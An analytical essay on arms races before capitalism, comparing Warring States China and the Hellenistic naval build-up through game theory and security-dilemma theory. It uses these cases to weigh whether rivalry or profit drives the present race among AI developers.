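# Arms races before capitalism: Warring States China, the Hellenistic navies and the argument about AI

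## The question and the terms it needs

An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up military strength in response to one another, beyond what each would build alone. The familiar examples are modern, such as the British and German battleship programmes before 1914 or the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Similar contests took place long before any country had a capitalist economy. Between about 453 and 221 BC, seven kingdoms in what is now China reorganised their armies, taxes and governments for war, until one of them, Qin, had conquered the other six. In some of the same decades, the generals who had divided Alexander the Great's empire began building the largest warships of antiquity around the eastern Mediterranean.

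The companies that build the most capable AI systems are racing one another, though many of the people who run them say they would rather go slower. Writers disagree about why they don't, and these cases bear on that dispute.

### Why AI developers race

One answer is that nobody can safely stop alone. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a common pace. At Davos that January, an interviewer had asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also spoke at Davos and said an enforceable agreement is hard to get, as Transformer's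 *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the same argument about countries, saying America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

This answer doesn't depend on money. It would apply to any two groups that could ruin each other and had no higher authority to enforce their promises. Competition that makes everyone give up something they value, with no lasting gain for anyone, is called Moloch, or the multipolar trap, after an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that includes both arms races and capitalism among its examples.

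Other writers think the companies are racing for money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies competing for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Amodei's worries had not led Anthropic to delay selling shares to the public. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues that nothing about the technology requires developers to retrain their models constantly at the largest possible scale, so the habit must come from market incentives. It points to Chinese developers, who work in a different political and economic system and give away smaller, cheaper models, and quotes the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism." If this is right, the remedies are taxes, antitrust law and new duties for corporations, and a treaty that left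 market incentives alone would not address the cause.

Many people hold both views. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom and also asked for coordination across the industry and between governments. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed both global competition and profit motives among the obstacles to a slowdown. A 2026 working paper from the Hoover Institution distinguishes two AI races, one among a few companies and one between two superpowers, so profit could drive the first and rivalry between states the second.

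A third view, less common in the debate about AI, is that some races happen because rulers want to dominate. Such a ruler arms because he expects to win, not because his rivals or a market force him to.

Arms races older than capitalism seem to offer a way to choose between the first two views. If rivals raced before any capitalist economy existed, capitalism cannot be necessary for racing. The Soviet Union is a more obvious example of racing without capitalism, but it is a poor test because its main rival was capitalist. A defender of the profit view can reply that American industry set the pace and the Soviets had to follow. That reply doesn't work for races around 300 BC, when none of the rivals were capitalist. But races can have more than one kind of cause, so showing that kings raced without shareholders would not show that shareholders play no part in races now.

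### Arms race, security dilemma, coordination failure

An arms race, by definition, requires both response and excess. A king who enlarges his army to put down rebels, or builds a huge ship to impress his subjects, is not in an arms race, even if a neighboring king happens to do the same.

A security dilemma exists when many of the means by which a state tries to become safer "decrease the security of others". This definition, quoted in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote the standard account. For example, cavalry raised to guard a border can also be used to invade, so neighbouring states respond by raising forces of their own. The idea became important because it explains how states that want nothing their neighbours have can still end up in competition and at war.

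The dilemma depends on the absence of a common authority, which scholars of international relations call anarchy. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) explained that states cannot hand ultimate control over their conduct to anyone above them, so each knows that the others cannot guarantee they will keep their promises.

A coordination failure is an outcome that all parties like less than another one they could reach if each could rely on the rest. Game theorists often reserve "coordination" for a narrower family of games, and *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) warns against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only model of cooperation problems. The broader sense is still useful here because what matters for policy is whether there is a deal that everybody would prefer to the race.

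### Three games

Two rivals each choose once whether to arm or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Three rankings are enough to show what is at stake.

| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arms and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 | 3 |
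| It holds back and the rival arms | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, arming is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, arming gives a payoff of 4 instead of 3; if the rival arms, it gives 2 instead of 1. So both arm and get 2, which is a coordination failure because mutual restraint would have given each 3. Trust alone does not solve the problem, since a ruler who was certain that the other side would keep its word would do best by breaking his own. The payoffs have to change, for example through inspections with penalties or the prospect of retaliation in later rounds.

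The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave to chase a hare. In this game, each side does best to show restraint if the other does (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and to arm if the other arms (2 rather than 1). Mutual restraint and mutual arming are therefore both stable once both sides expect them. Mutual arming is again a coordination failure, because each side gets 2 when it could have had 4.

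In the stag hunt, how much a ruler must trust his rival depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Suppose the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth, and not only how the outcomes rank. If a ruler thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to him and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If the worst outcome is conquest, with a value of −8 instead of 1, he has to be about 91 per cent sure of his neighbour before he holds back, so two kings who both prefer peace to any other outcome can arm against each other over fairly small doubts.

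In deadlock, arming is again the better choice whatever the rival does (4 against 2, and 3 against 1), so both arm. Each gets 3, whereas mutual restraint would have given each only 2. This is not a coordination failure, because no other outcome is better for both. The same is true if only one rival has these preferences and the other ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma. Both still arm, and a move to mutual restraint would leave the first worse off and the second better off. A domination-seeker, meaning a state that wants to conquer its rivals and not only to be safe from them, may well rank a contest it expects to win above a peace that leaves everyone in place.

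The prisoner's dilemma and deadlock are hard for a historian to tell apart because in both, each side arms regardless of what the other does. They differ only in whether each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual arming. A historian cannot infer that preference from counts of soldiers or ships, and needs evidence of what the rulers wanted or what they did when someone offered terms.

Statements about AI have the same ambiguity. Bessent added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. That ranks "we hold back and they don't" last, as all three games do, so the remark doesn't distinguish between them. Hassabis's answer at Davos, taken at face value, rules out deadlock for him but fits either of the other two games. Amodei is harder to place because the answer depends on what counts as restraint. He wants a slower pace, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he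 called a full stop both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Only the first of those objections fits a coordination failure.

People can also be wrong about which game they are in. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, pointed out that the fact that many people are building AI fast does not show that speed is in their interest. She compares them to cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get one in before its enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The racers' behaviour is evidence of what they believe, and only indirectly of what they stand to gain.

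These models are crude. Wagner (1983) argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts scholars have used them to explain. Real rivals choose many times, there are often more than two of them, and their preferences shift as they grow stronger or weaker. Although the games can't show what happened in ancient China, we can use them to identify the facts we would need to call an arms race a trap.

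### Capitalism and market exchange

Capitalism here means an economy in which producers depend on markets to survive and must reinvest profit to stay in business. Market exchange, which is just buying and selling for money, is far older.

The difference shows when someone does badly in the market. A farmer who eats what he grows and sells the surplus loses some comforts when prices fall, but a firm that buys everything it uses and sells everything it makes goes out of business. The firm has to keep up with cheaper or better competitors whether or not its owners are greedy. This compulsion gives the profit view its force, because without it the view would be only that people like money, which is true of most societies on record.

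A society "before capitalism" can therefore still have markets. The Chinese kingdoms and Alexander's successors both used coin and had merchants, and they had greed too. The diplomat Zhang Yi told the king of Qin that an alliance of Qin's enemies was impractical because even brothers fight over money, and Qin went on to bribe officials at rival courts with great success. The ancient cases can still test whether rivals raced when no producer's survival depended on out-competing others in a market, but they can test only that.

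### The two ancient cases

The Zhou kings once held some authority over China's regional lords, but they permanently lost their military and political dominance after an attack in 771 BC, and the lords' domains grew into independent states. In 453 BC three clans split one of the strongest, Jin, into Han, Wei and Zhao. These three, with Qin in the west, Chu in the south, Qi in the east and Yan in the north-east, were the seven main rivals of the Warring States period. Qi and Qin were separate states, and by 288 BC they were the two strongest. The political scientist Victoria Hui has compared this system with early modern Europe, where no state conquered all the rest. In her account in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), Wei and then Qi rose and overreached, while Qin, which had lost land to Wei as late as 385 BC, reorganised its army, taxes and administration from 356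 BC. A century later Qin held about half the territory in the system. It conquered the other six states between 230 and 221 BC, and its king took the title of First Emperor.

The second case begins with the death of Alexander of Macedon in 323 BC. He left an empire that ran from Greece to the edge of India and no heir able to rule it, and his generals fought over it for some forty years. Three dynasties emerged: the Ptolemies in Egypt, the Seleucids in Syria and the lands to its east, and the Antigonids in Macedonia. Historians call their age Hellenistic. The successors also fought at sea, in oared warships that grew larger over time. *The Age of Titans* (Murray, 2011) gives the length of the longest as about 400 feet. Rome defeated the kingdoms one after another. Cleopatra, the last Ptolemy to rule Egypt in her own right, tried with Mark Antony to revive the old style of naval power. Octavian,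 the future emperor Augustus, beat them at Actium in 31 BC.

| Date (BC) | Region | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 453 | China | Three clans split Jin into Han, Wei and Zhao |
| 356 | China | Qin begins its reforms |
| 341 | China | Qi defeats Wei and becomes the leading power |
| 323 | Mediterranean | Alexander dies and his generals divide the empire |
| 307 | China | Zhao sets up an independent cavalry |
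| 306 | Mediterranean | Antigonus and his son Demetrius take the title of king, and other generals soon follow |
| 301 | Mediterranean | A coalition defeats and kills Antigonus at Ipsus |
| 284 | China | An alliance crushes Qi, which leaves Qin as the plain threat to the rest |
| about 276 | Mediterranean | The Antigonids secure Macedonia |
| 260 | China | Qin destroys Zhao's army |
| 247 | China | The last effective alliance against Qin wins in the field, then breaks up |
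| 230–221 | China | Qin conquers the six other states |
| 168 | Mediterranean | Rome ends the Antigonid kingdom |
| 31 | Mediterranean | Octavian wins at Actium |

The two contests overlapped for about a century, but there is no record of dealings between the two sets of rulers, so they count as separate cases rather than one idea that spread.

### Where the answer turns

In an arms race, rivals build up their forces in response to one another. Armies and ships may also grow at the same time for separate reasons. The Chinese states probably did respond to one another, since Qin modelled its reforms on the earlier programmes of its competitors, especially Wei. Modern writers have applied the label "arms race" to the Hellenistic fleets, but it fits only if states built new and larger ships in response to a rival's.

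Whether the rulers wanted safety or conquest matters just as much, because that distinguishes a coordination failure from deadlock. Hui counted the wars that involved at least one great power. Qin started 11 of 161 in the three centuries before its reforms, and 51 of 95 afterwards. That does not look like a state arming out of fear, even though Qin claimed at the time that it only wanted to regain its old place among the powers. But its victims, the other six states, were aggressive too, and attacked one another in 27 of those 95 wars.

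The fact that an arms race was ancient does not mean that no one sought profit from it. Conquest could enrich a ruler without any market, because it gave him land and the people who worked it. A ruler who armed for this reason was seeking gain, but competitors' prices did not force him to arm.

The Warring States had a precedent for stopping, since Chu and the undivided Jin had made peace in 546 BC after roughly a century in which neither could subdue the other. But those two were equals, and by 257 BC, on Hui's reckoning, Qin was stronger than the other six states combined. Even so, an alliance drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River in 247 BC.

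## The view that rivalry without a common authority is enough

Fear of a growing neighbour is one of the oldest explanations of war. In *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the Athenian general Thucydides listed the complaints that Athens and Sparta made against each other before they went to war in 431 BC, but he thought the real cause was "the growth of the power of Athens, and the alarm which this inspired" in Sparta (trans. Richard Crawley). He also thought the Spartans voted for war less because of their allies' arguments than because they feared Athens, which already ruled most of Greece.

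Trade and greed play no part in this explanation. But it accounts for a war rather than an arms race, and it leaves open why Athens had grown. Elsewhere in the book, Athenian envoys tell the Spartans that fear first drove Athens to build its empire, and that honour and interest followed. The text that supporters of this view like to quote therefore includes honour and interest as motives alongside fear.

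The political scientist John Herz gave the pattern its modern name, the security dilemma. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz 1950), published after both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested atomic bombs, treated their rivalry as the extreme case of a problem "with which human societies have had to grapple since the dawn of history." The problem arises wherever groups live side by side without a common authority. Because none ever feels entirely secure, their efforts to be safe have no natural stopping point.

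Herz claimed only that the circle of fear can operate without an economic motive, not that it always does. He considered economics relevant, and complained in a footnote that liberal economists played down the economic factor and that Marxist critics of imperialism tended to overlook power.

### When rivals can feel safe

Most states don't arm as fast as they can all the time, as they would if fear always led to more fear. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used two variables to try to explain why fear escalates in some cases and not in others.

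One factor is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying a rival's army and taking his land is easier than protecting one's own. Jervis was especially concerned with how much a state must spend to offset its rival's spending. Suppose a king raises 1,000 extra soldiers, and his neighbour, behind good walls, needs only 500 more to feel as safe as before. The first king responds with 250, and the additions keep halving until the two kingdoms have added about 2,000 men between them. If attack has the advantage and each addition takes 1.2 times as many men to offset, the additions grow from 1,000 to 1,200 to 1,440 and so on, and stop only when one king cannot pay for more.

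When attack has the advantage, states also gain by striking first. Wars become short and profitable for the winner, so a state can't wait for clear evidence that its neighbour is arming. Jervis added that in such periods states tend to expand abroad and also consolidate power at home, for instance by destroying feudal barons.

The other variable is whether a state's neighbours can tell its defensive arms from offensive ones. A city wall cannot be used to attack another city, so a ruler who builds only walls makes himself safer without making his neighbours less safe. Warships can be used for both defence and attack. Jervis gave the example of Britain, which needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, so it threatened Germany whether or not the British meant it to.

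Putting the two variables together produces four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Even satisfied states must behave like aggressors, and arms races are likely. | A security dilemma exists, but a milder one. States of roughly equal strength can often all be safe. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. A neighbour's choice of weapons gives warning. | Doubly stable. Satisfied states have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

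Jervis thought Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world, mostly because its leaders expected attack to win quickly. The war then showed that trenches and machine guns favored defenders. He argued that if the leaders had understood the weapons they already owned, they would have been living in the doubly stable world. So an arms race can start from a mistaken belief about technology as well as from the technology itself.

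He also judged that most of history comes closest to the milder dilemma at the top right. Walls and obstacles usually made attack harder than defence, but the armies behind the walls could also march out. This is a problem for the view that the lack of a common authority is enough to explain severe arms races. On Jervis's account, that lack should usually produce wary neighbours who arm only up to a point. A runaway race needs another cause, such as a real or imagined advantage for the attacker, or states so fragile that they cannot survive one mistake. He noted that states able to survive a first attack can wait to see what their rivals do.

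### Whether all competitors behave alike

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, founded neorealism, which explains what states do by the absence of an authority above them and the distribution of strength among them, and sets aside each state's character. His *Theory of International Politics* (1979) borrowed its model from economics. Firms that each look after themselves create a market without intending to, and then suffer if they do badly in it. Waltz argued that states create an international system in the same way. In his account, states that fail to protect themselves suffer, others imitate the military methods of the most successful, and competitors become more alike whatever their governments or economies.

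The claim covers every period in which political units have competed freely. Answering his critics, Waltz said that very different kinds of units had practised balance-of-power politics for thousands of years, and he cited ancient China as an example. The Warring States seem to fit, since seven kingdoms competed without an effective overlord, and Qin, which eventually conquered the others, took its reforms largely from them. Hui has since used the same kingdoms to argue against Waltz.

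In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz contrasted his position with that of Hans Morgenthau, an older realist who thought statesmen always strove for more power as an end in itself. Waltz saw power as a means to safety and thought a state could have too much of it as well as too little. A weak state invites attack, while a very strong one gives the others a reason to arm and combine against it. Waltz's rulers therefore don't need to be ambitious to join an arms race; they would race only because they couldn't count on the others to stop, whereas Morgenthau's would race even if everyone else were content to stop.

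The theory that capitalism keeps the world divided reverses this order of causes. Ruggie, in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, called Waltz's book a mirror image of that position, citing the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein as an example of it. Wallerstein held that capitalism has flourished because its world economy contains many political systems rather than one, and that capitalism's needs help keep it that way. For Waltz, competition among states needs no such support. Ancient kingdoms show that a system of rival states can exist without capitalism, but they don't refute Wallerstein, who was writing about the modern world.

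The historian Arthur Eckstein applied Waltz's theory to the ancient Mediterranean in *Mediterranean Anarchy, Interstate War, and the Rise of Rome* (2006). He rejected other historians' view that Rome's conquests came from an unusual appetite for war, arguing that Carthage, the Hellenistic kingdoms and many smaller Greek states were just as warlike, in a world with almost no international law. He thought Rome differed in its skill at absorbing outsiders and managing allies, which gave it more men than its enemies.

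Eckstein's evidence shows that ferocity was general among these states, which is strong evidence against the idea that Rome was peculiar. It gives less support to the claim that fear was the cause, because a shared culture that honoured conquerors would also make every state ferocious.

In *War in Human Civilization* (2006), the historian of war Azar Gat argued that hunter-gatherers and village farmers without a state also faced the security dilemma and ran arms races. They did much of their killing in raids and ambushes, in which the attackers ran little risk and a sleeping camp could do little to defend itself. In Jervis's terms, attack had a large advantage, so even a group that wanted peace had a reason to strike first. Gat compared these arms races to the growth of trees, which put enormous resources into their trunks only because other trees would otherwise take their light.

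Gat, however, thought that people first fought over food, territory and mates, and that the insecurity this created then became a further cause of war. The trees fit his account too, since there would be no race upwards if light were unlimited. Herz, by contrast, thought that groups that want nothing from each other can still end up enemies. Neither theory requires capitalism, but Gat's does require a conflict over something scarce.

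### Capitalism and arms races as examples of one pattern

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) applies the idea to far more than war. Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which Moloch is a god who devours a civilisation. Many readers take the god to stand for capitalism. Alexander granted that capitalism is "definitely a piece of it, even a big piece", but thought this reading didn't quite fit. He listed fourteen traps, with capitalism as the fifth and arms races as the eighth.

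In one of Alexander's examples, a capitalist runs a sweatshop in a cutthroat industry. He might like to pay his workers more, but he would have to raise his prices, and cheaper rivals would put him out of business. In another, countries spend between 5 and 30 per cent of their budgets on defence. They would all be better off with no armies, but a country that disarms alone risks invasion. In both contests, someone finds a way to do better by sacrificing something else of value, and competitors who refuse to do the same drop out. Once everyone left has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about what they were before, and the thing they gave up is gone. The LessWrong page *Moloch* describes the result as a bad Nash equilibrium, an outcome that no party can improve for itself by changing course alone.

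Alexander named four things that slow the process down: spare resources, physical limits, contests that reward pleasing people, and coordination. Of his two examples, the third applies to competition between firms but not to war between kingdoms. A firm has to sell something its customers want and offer terms its workers will accept, so market competition serves some human wishes even while it overrides others. Alexander thought this protection fragile, but an army has no need to please the people it is meant to defeat. His account therefore implies that a race between kingdoms could do more damage than one between firms.

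Alexander uses "coordination" to mean agreements plus some way of enforcing them. Governments stop arms races inside their borders by keeping a monopoly on force, and he expected that an effective world government would quickly end international ones. He also described a monarch as standing above every competition, free of the incentives that trap everyone else. But the seven monarchs of the Warring States competed with one another, and a king also needs generals and officials who might prefer a different ruler.

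Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety have applied the same reasoning to states and companies that build AI. In their overview of catastrophic AI risks (2023), they imagined military leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a new AI weapon if they build it, and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they don't. The figures are illustrative. If building the weapon removed all risk of defeat, it would look worthwhile to anyone who thought defeat was more than about a tenth as bad as losing control. If it still left an even chance of defeat, the threshold would be about a fifth. When two countries each take a separate 10 per cent risk, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 per cent, and neither can reduce the risk from its rival's weapon by not building its own.

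They use the history of OpenAI to make the point about companies. The founders' intentions seem to have mattered less than the cost of staying in the race. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to be free of the need to earn a return. In 2019 it restructured to let investors earn a capped profit, because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left and founded Anthropic, which then decided it had to sell products too.

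But this story is about raising money, and someone who blames capitalism could use it just as well. The same is true of some of the older disasters that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Boeing rushed out the 737 Max to compete with Airbus, and 346 people died in two crashes. That was a race between rivals, but it took place in a market. Ford decided against an $11 repair to the Pinto's fuel tank mainly to save money. Examples from business can't show whether rivalry would be enough without a market, because they all involve one.

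### What kingdoms without capitalism should have done

If the view is right, ancient kingdoms that could destroy one another should have built up their arms whatever their economies were like, and most sharply where attacking was advantageous. They should have copied whichever rival was winning. A king who refused to copy because of cost or tradition should have lost territory to the kings who did.

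Escalation alone would not confirm the view, because rulers bent on conquest would escalate too. States that armed heavily despite wanting nothing from their neighbours would be better evidence. There would be good reason to doubt the view if dangerous rivals kept their armies small for generations, or if arms races began only once markets had reached some new stage.

On this view, an arms race should have ended only through an enforceable agreement or one side's victory. Even in modern times, Coe and Dalton (2023) observed, comprehensive attempts to limit arms have been rare. The major powers tried between the world wars, and the superpowers tried at the start of the Cold War. The difficulty of enforcement would explain this rarity, but so would deadlock, in which rivals prefer the race and have no reason to sign anything. Herz allowed for another outcome. In a 1942 passage quoted in the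 encyclopaedia article *John H. Herz*, he wrote that competition for power leads either to one unit's predominance or to a balance in which the units go on existing side by side. Under a balance, they avoid conquest but have to stay armed.

### Does this make history timeless?

John Hobson, a scholar of international relations, has accused neorealists of "tempocentrism", by which he means reading the present back into the past until all periods look the same. They start from modern sovereign states, find anarchy in every period, and conclude that nothing important has changed since Thucydides. But in much of medieval Europe a lord could owe service to more than one king and a bishop could answer to both king and pope, so it isn't obvious which groups were the competing units. A theory that assumes those units from the start can't explain how they came to exist.

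The best reply is that the claim is conditional. It requires only that separate armed units with nobody above them will put pressure on one another wherever they exist, not that every society consists of such units. The Chinese kingdoms were such units by the fourth century BC, and so were the larger successor kingdoms after Alexander's death. The pressure can also vary, because Jervis's variables can differ from one century to the next.

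I think the reply rescues the theory but not the word "enough".

China had lacked an effective common authority since 771 BC, but its kingdoms rebuilt their whole societies for war only several centuries later. The lack of a common authority alone therefore can't explain why the change came when it did. The explanation has to include whatever made conquest easier or let the kingdoms tax and conscript so many more people.

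### Does it assume too much selfishness?

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, answered Alexander's essay almost line by line. He thought Alexander had assumed that people are 100 per cent selfish, and that they could escape many of the traps if the figure were 95. He pointed out that people often cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, even when the players are actual prisoners, and that most real dealings are repeated, which gives each side a reason to cooperate. On arms races, he noted that Canada and Mexico could not stop an American invasion and yet don't face one, that some countries live happily without an army, and that nuclear stockpiles had shrunk since the Cold War. He thought arms races become a serious problem only if the competing sides are purely selfish and also can't see where selfishness leads.

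Weakness does not always bring invasion, and repetition does make restraint easier, though it helps less when losing one round means losing the kingdom. But the security dilemma doesn't depend on selfishness. In the stag hunt, both sides prefer peace to any other outcome, but they can still arm because they doubt each other. A king who cares deeply about his subjects may be less willing to risk trusting a neighbour, since his subjects would suffer if he were wrong.

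Jervis addressed whether rivals see where the race leads by citing a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

Ricón made a more damaging point in passing. He wrote that sweatshop owners perhaps don't care much about their workers, in which case low wages reflect what the owners want and there is no coordination problem to solve. Some kings may likewise have armed because they wanted their neighbours' land. The view could still be right if only a few rulers wanted this, because one would be enough to make peaceful neighbours arm, and no higher authority would restrain him. But if most rulers wanted their neighbours' land, few would have accepted an enforceable agreement.

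## The view that capitalism produces its own kind of race

Some Marxist historians accept that kings ran arms races long before capitalism, but don't think this undermines the claim that profit drives races now. On their view, the people at the top of every kind of economy have a particular way of getting richer, which determines what they compete at. Kings and lords got richer by force, so they competed in military strength, while capitalists get richer by producing more cheaply or selling something new, so they compete in technology.

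### Why lords invested in force

The American historian Robert Brenner (1996) made this argument about medieval Europe in *Auges y declives de la servidumbre en Europa durante la Edad Media*, an essay on the rise and decline of serfdom. He began with the fact that most peasants held their own land, so they could feed their families without renting a field or working for wages. A lord therefore couldn't get anything out of them merely by owning property, and had to use force or the threat of force.

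Brenner thought it was hardly ever worthwhile for a lord to try to make his estate more productive instead. Better tools need careful workers, and peasants with land of their own had no reason to work carefully for someone else. The lord couldn't threaten to dismiss them, and the cost of supervising them would have cancelled out the gains. If he evicted them and offered the land at a commercial rent, they could leave for another lord's estate.

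That left two ways to raise his income. He could have new land cleared, where there was any. Or he could spend his surplus on knights, castles, courts and tax collectors, and use them to take more from his own peasants or from other lords. Brenner called this second way political accumulation, meaning growing richer by building up force to seize land and labour rather than by raising productivity.

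If a lord hires five more knights and uses them to seize a village whose dues can support eight, he has made a good investment. The neighbour who lost the village then has to find more knights or lose another. Brenner argued that, over the centuries, a kind of natural selection favoured states that were larger, more complex and better at coercion. He compared lords to capitalists, arguing that in the long run lords depended on improving their political and military capacity just as capitalists depend on improving their productive techniques.

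This resembles Waltz's theory of competition among states, but Waltz's states fight to survive, whereas Brenner's lords fight to make a living. The lords also used some of their force to control peasants rather than to fight rivals. Brenner agreed with historians of France who thought that eleventh-century castles served this purpose, because they were built too late to defend against the earlier invasions. Such castles are not part of an arms race until neighbours start to worry about them.

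Benno Teschke, a scholar of international relations, applied the same reasoning to the monarchies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. These kings owned their states much as a family owns an estate, and enlarged them by war, marriage and inheritance. His article *Theorizing the Westphalian system of states* (2002) traces their conflicts to "the competitive logic of geopolitical accumulation", which he thought realist theories could not explain.

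The wars of succession are good evidence for his view. When the king of Spain died childless in 1700, a dispute over which relative should inherit led to more than a decade of war across Europe. It is hard to see why inheritance would matter so much unless states were family property. But this explains what the monarchs fought over better than why they armed. France's neighbours had reason to fear a French prince on the Spanish throne whether or not they saw states as family property.

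### Why capitalist producers can't stand still

In *The Origin of Capitalism* (2002), the political theorist Ellen Meiksins Wood argued that dependence on the market sets capitalism apart. Workers depend on it because they have to sell their labour, and employers depend on it because they have no armed force of their own to collect money if nobody buys what they sell.

Like Brenner, she thought the compulsion to compete began in the English countryside, where by the sixteenth century many farmers held leases at rents that moved with the market. A tenant who farmed less productively than his neighbours could lose his fields to a higher bidder. Before that, most people who grew food had not had to compete for their land.

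A producer that catches up with its rivals still has to keep cutting its costs. Suppose ten firms make the same cloth for £10 a bolt and sell it for £11. One of them finds a machine that cuts its cost to £8, and it lowers its price to £9.50. The other nine would now lose 50p on every bolt, so they must buy the machine or close. Once all of them have it, competition pushes the price down to about £9, and the first firm is back to earning £1 a bolt and has to find another machine to earn more.

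On this view, capitalism is new in that its technical change never stops. Ancient rulers improved their weapons and armies, sometimes quickly, but they could stop when they felt safe or had won, whereas a cloth maker under capitalism has to keep improving even in a country with no enemies. In Wood's account, this makes capitalism the only kind of society with a built-in drive to raise the productivity of labour by technical means.

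The source of the money is also different. A king paid for his fleet out of taxes, tribute and plunder, and could keep it for years even if it earned nothing. A company can raise far more from private investors, but only while they expect a return. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026) cites an estimate of $700 billion for capital spending on AI in 2026. If all of that went on equipment that lasts five years, and investors wanted 10 per cent a year, the equipment would have to bring in about $210 billion in its first year, not counting the cost of electricity and staff. The assumptions are illustrative, but the calculation shows why a company that has borrowed on this scale can't easily choose to sell less for a while.

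### What this does to the ancient evidence

If Brenner and Wood are right, the arms races of the Warring States and the Hellenistic kingdoms could tell us little about whether profit drives the race to build AI. Arms races existed before capitalism, but profit could still be a cause of this one and should be investigated.

Brenner's theory predicts that races also happen without capitalism. Applying it to the ancient kingdoms takes some stretching, because he was writing mainly about western Europe between the eleventh and fifteenth centuries, where individual lords extracted payments from individual peasants. A kingdom that taxed its peasants through officials is closer to his account of France in a later period, where nobles lived off posts in a centralised state. Some soldiers in both Warring States China and the Hellenistic kingdoms also fought for money.

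Brenner's theory implies that ancient kings might not have wanted to agree to stop their arms races. A ruler who can grow much richer only at his neighbours' expense would have to give up that chance in a lasting peace, so he may prefer conflict to mutual restraint, a situation game theorists call deadlock. Firms, however, often want mutual restraint, which is why governments have laws against cartels. Competition over prices is usually closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the sellers would be better off if none of them cut prices. AI companies may be different, because one that expects to win the whole market might prefer to race.

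### Two kinds of competition that joined

In this theory, lords compete by force and capitalists compete by price and invention. The British and German battleship programmes don't fit neatly into either category. Governments ordered the ships for reasons an ancient king would have understood, but private companies such as Krupp and Vickers built much of what went into them.

The Marxist theorist Alex Callinicos answered this in *Imperialism and Global Political Economy* (2009) by describing two kinds of competition with different logics. Firms compete for profit, while states compete for security, territory and influence. Competition between states is much older, and Callinicos relied on Brenner's account of it for the period before capitalism.

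The two joined, he argued, in the later nineteenth century, when war came to depend on railways, steel and mass-produced guns. A government could no longer be a great power without modern industry, so it had to care whether its capitalists were doing well. Companies with business abroad wanted a strong government behind them. The people who run states and the people who run firms want different things, and neither group simply takes orders from the other, but they depend on each other.

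This brings Callinicos much closer to Waltz. He wrote in a 2007 article that any Marxist analysis of international relations must include a "realist moment", which takes seriously how states assess one another. He could therefore agree that the American and Chinese governments would watch each other's AI programmes whatever shareholders wanted. He would still dispute that such rivalry works the same way in every period, since under capitalism a state's power depends on firms that have to make a profit. His account also suggests that neither of the usual remedies is enough, because states would remain rivals if one country took the profit out of AI, and companies would still compete for customers under a treaty that ignored them.

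American policy on AI seems to follow two logics that usually lead to the same policies but sometimes conflict. Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, describes a government that has ordered its agencies to weaken environmental protections and permit rules so that companies can build data centres, and has tried to block state and local regulation of AI. The companies have little reason to object to these measures. But the government has also restricted exports of advanced chips. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, report that the restrictions closed off a huge market and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. A government that cared only about its companies' profits would have little reason to restrict those exports.

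That isn't quite decisive, because the companies have different interests. Restrictions that cost Nvidia sales may help American developers who would otherwise face better-equipped Chinese competitors. Still, the chip rules are easier to explain if security matters in its own right.

### What critics of the AI industry claim

People who blame profit for the AI race could mean that profit is necessary for any race, that it is the main cause of this one, or only that it worsens a race that would have happened anyway. Arms races between ancient kingdoms can disprove only the first claim.

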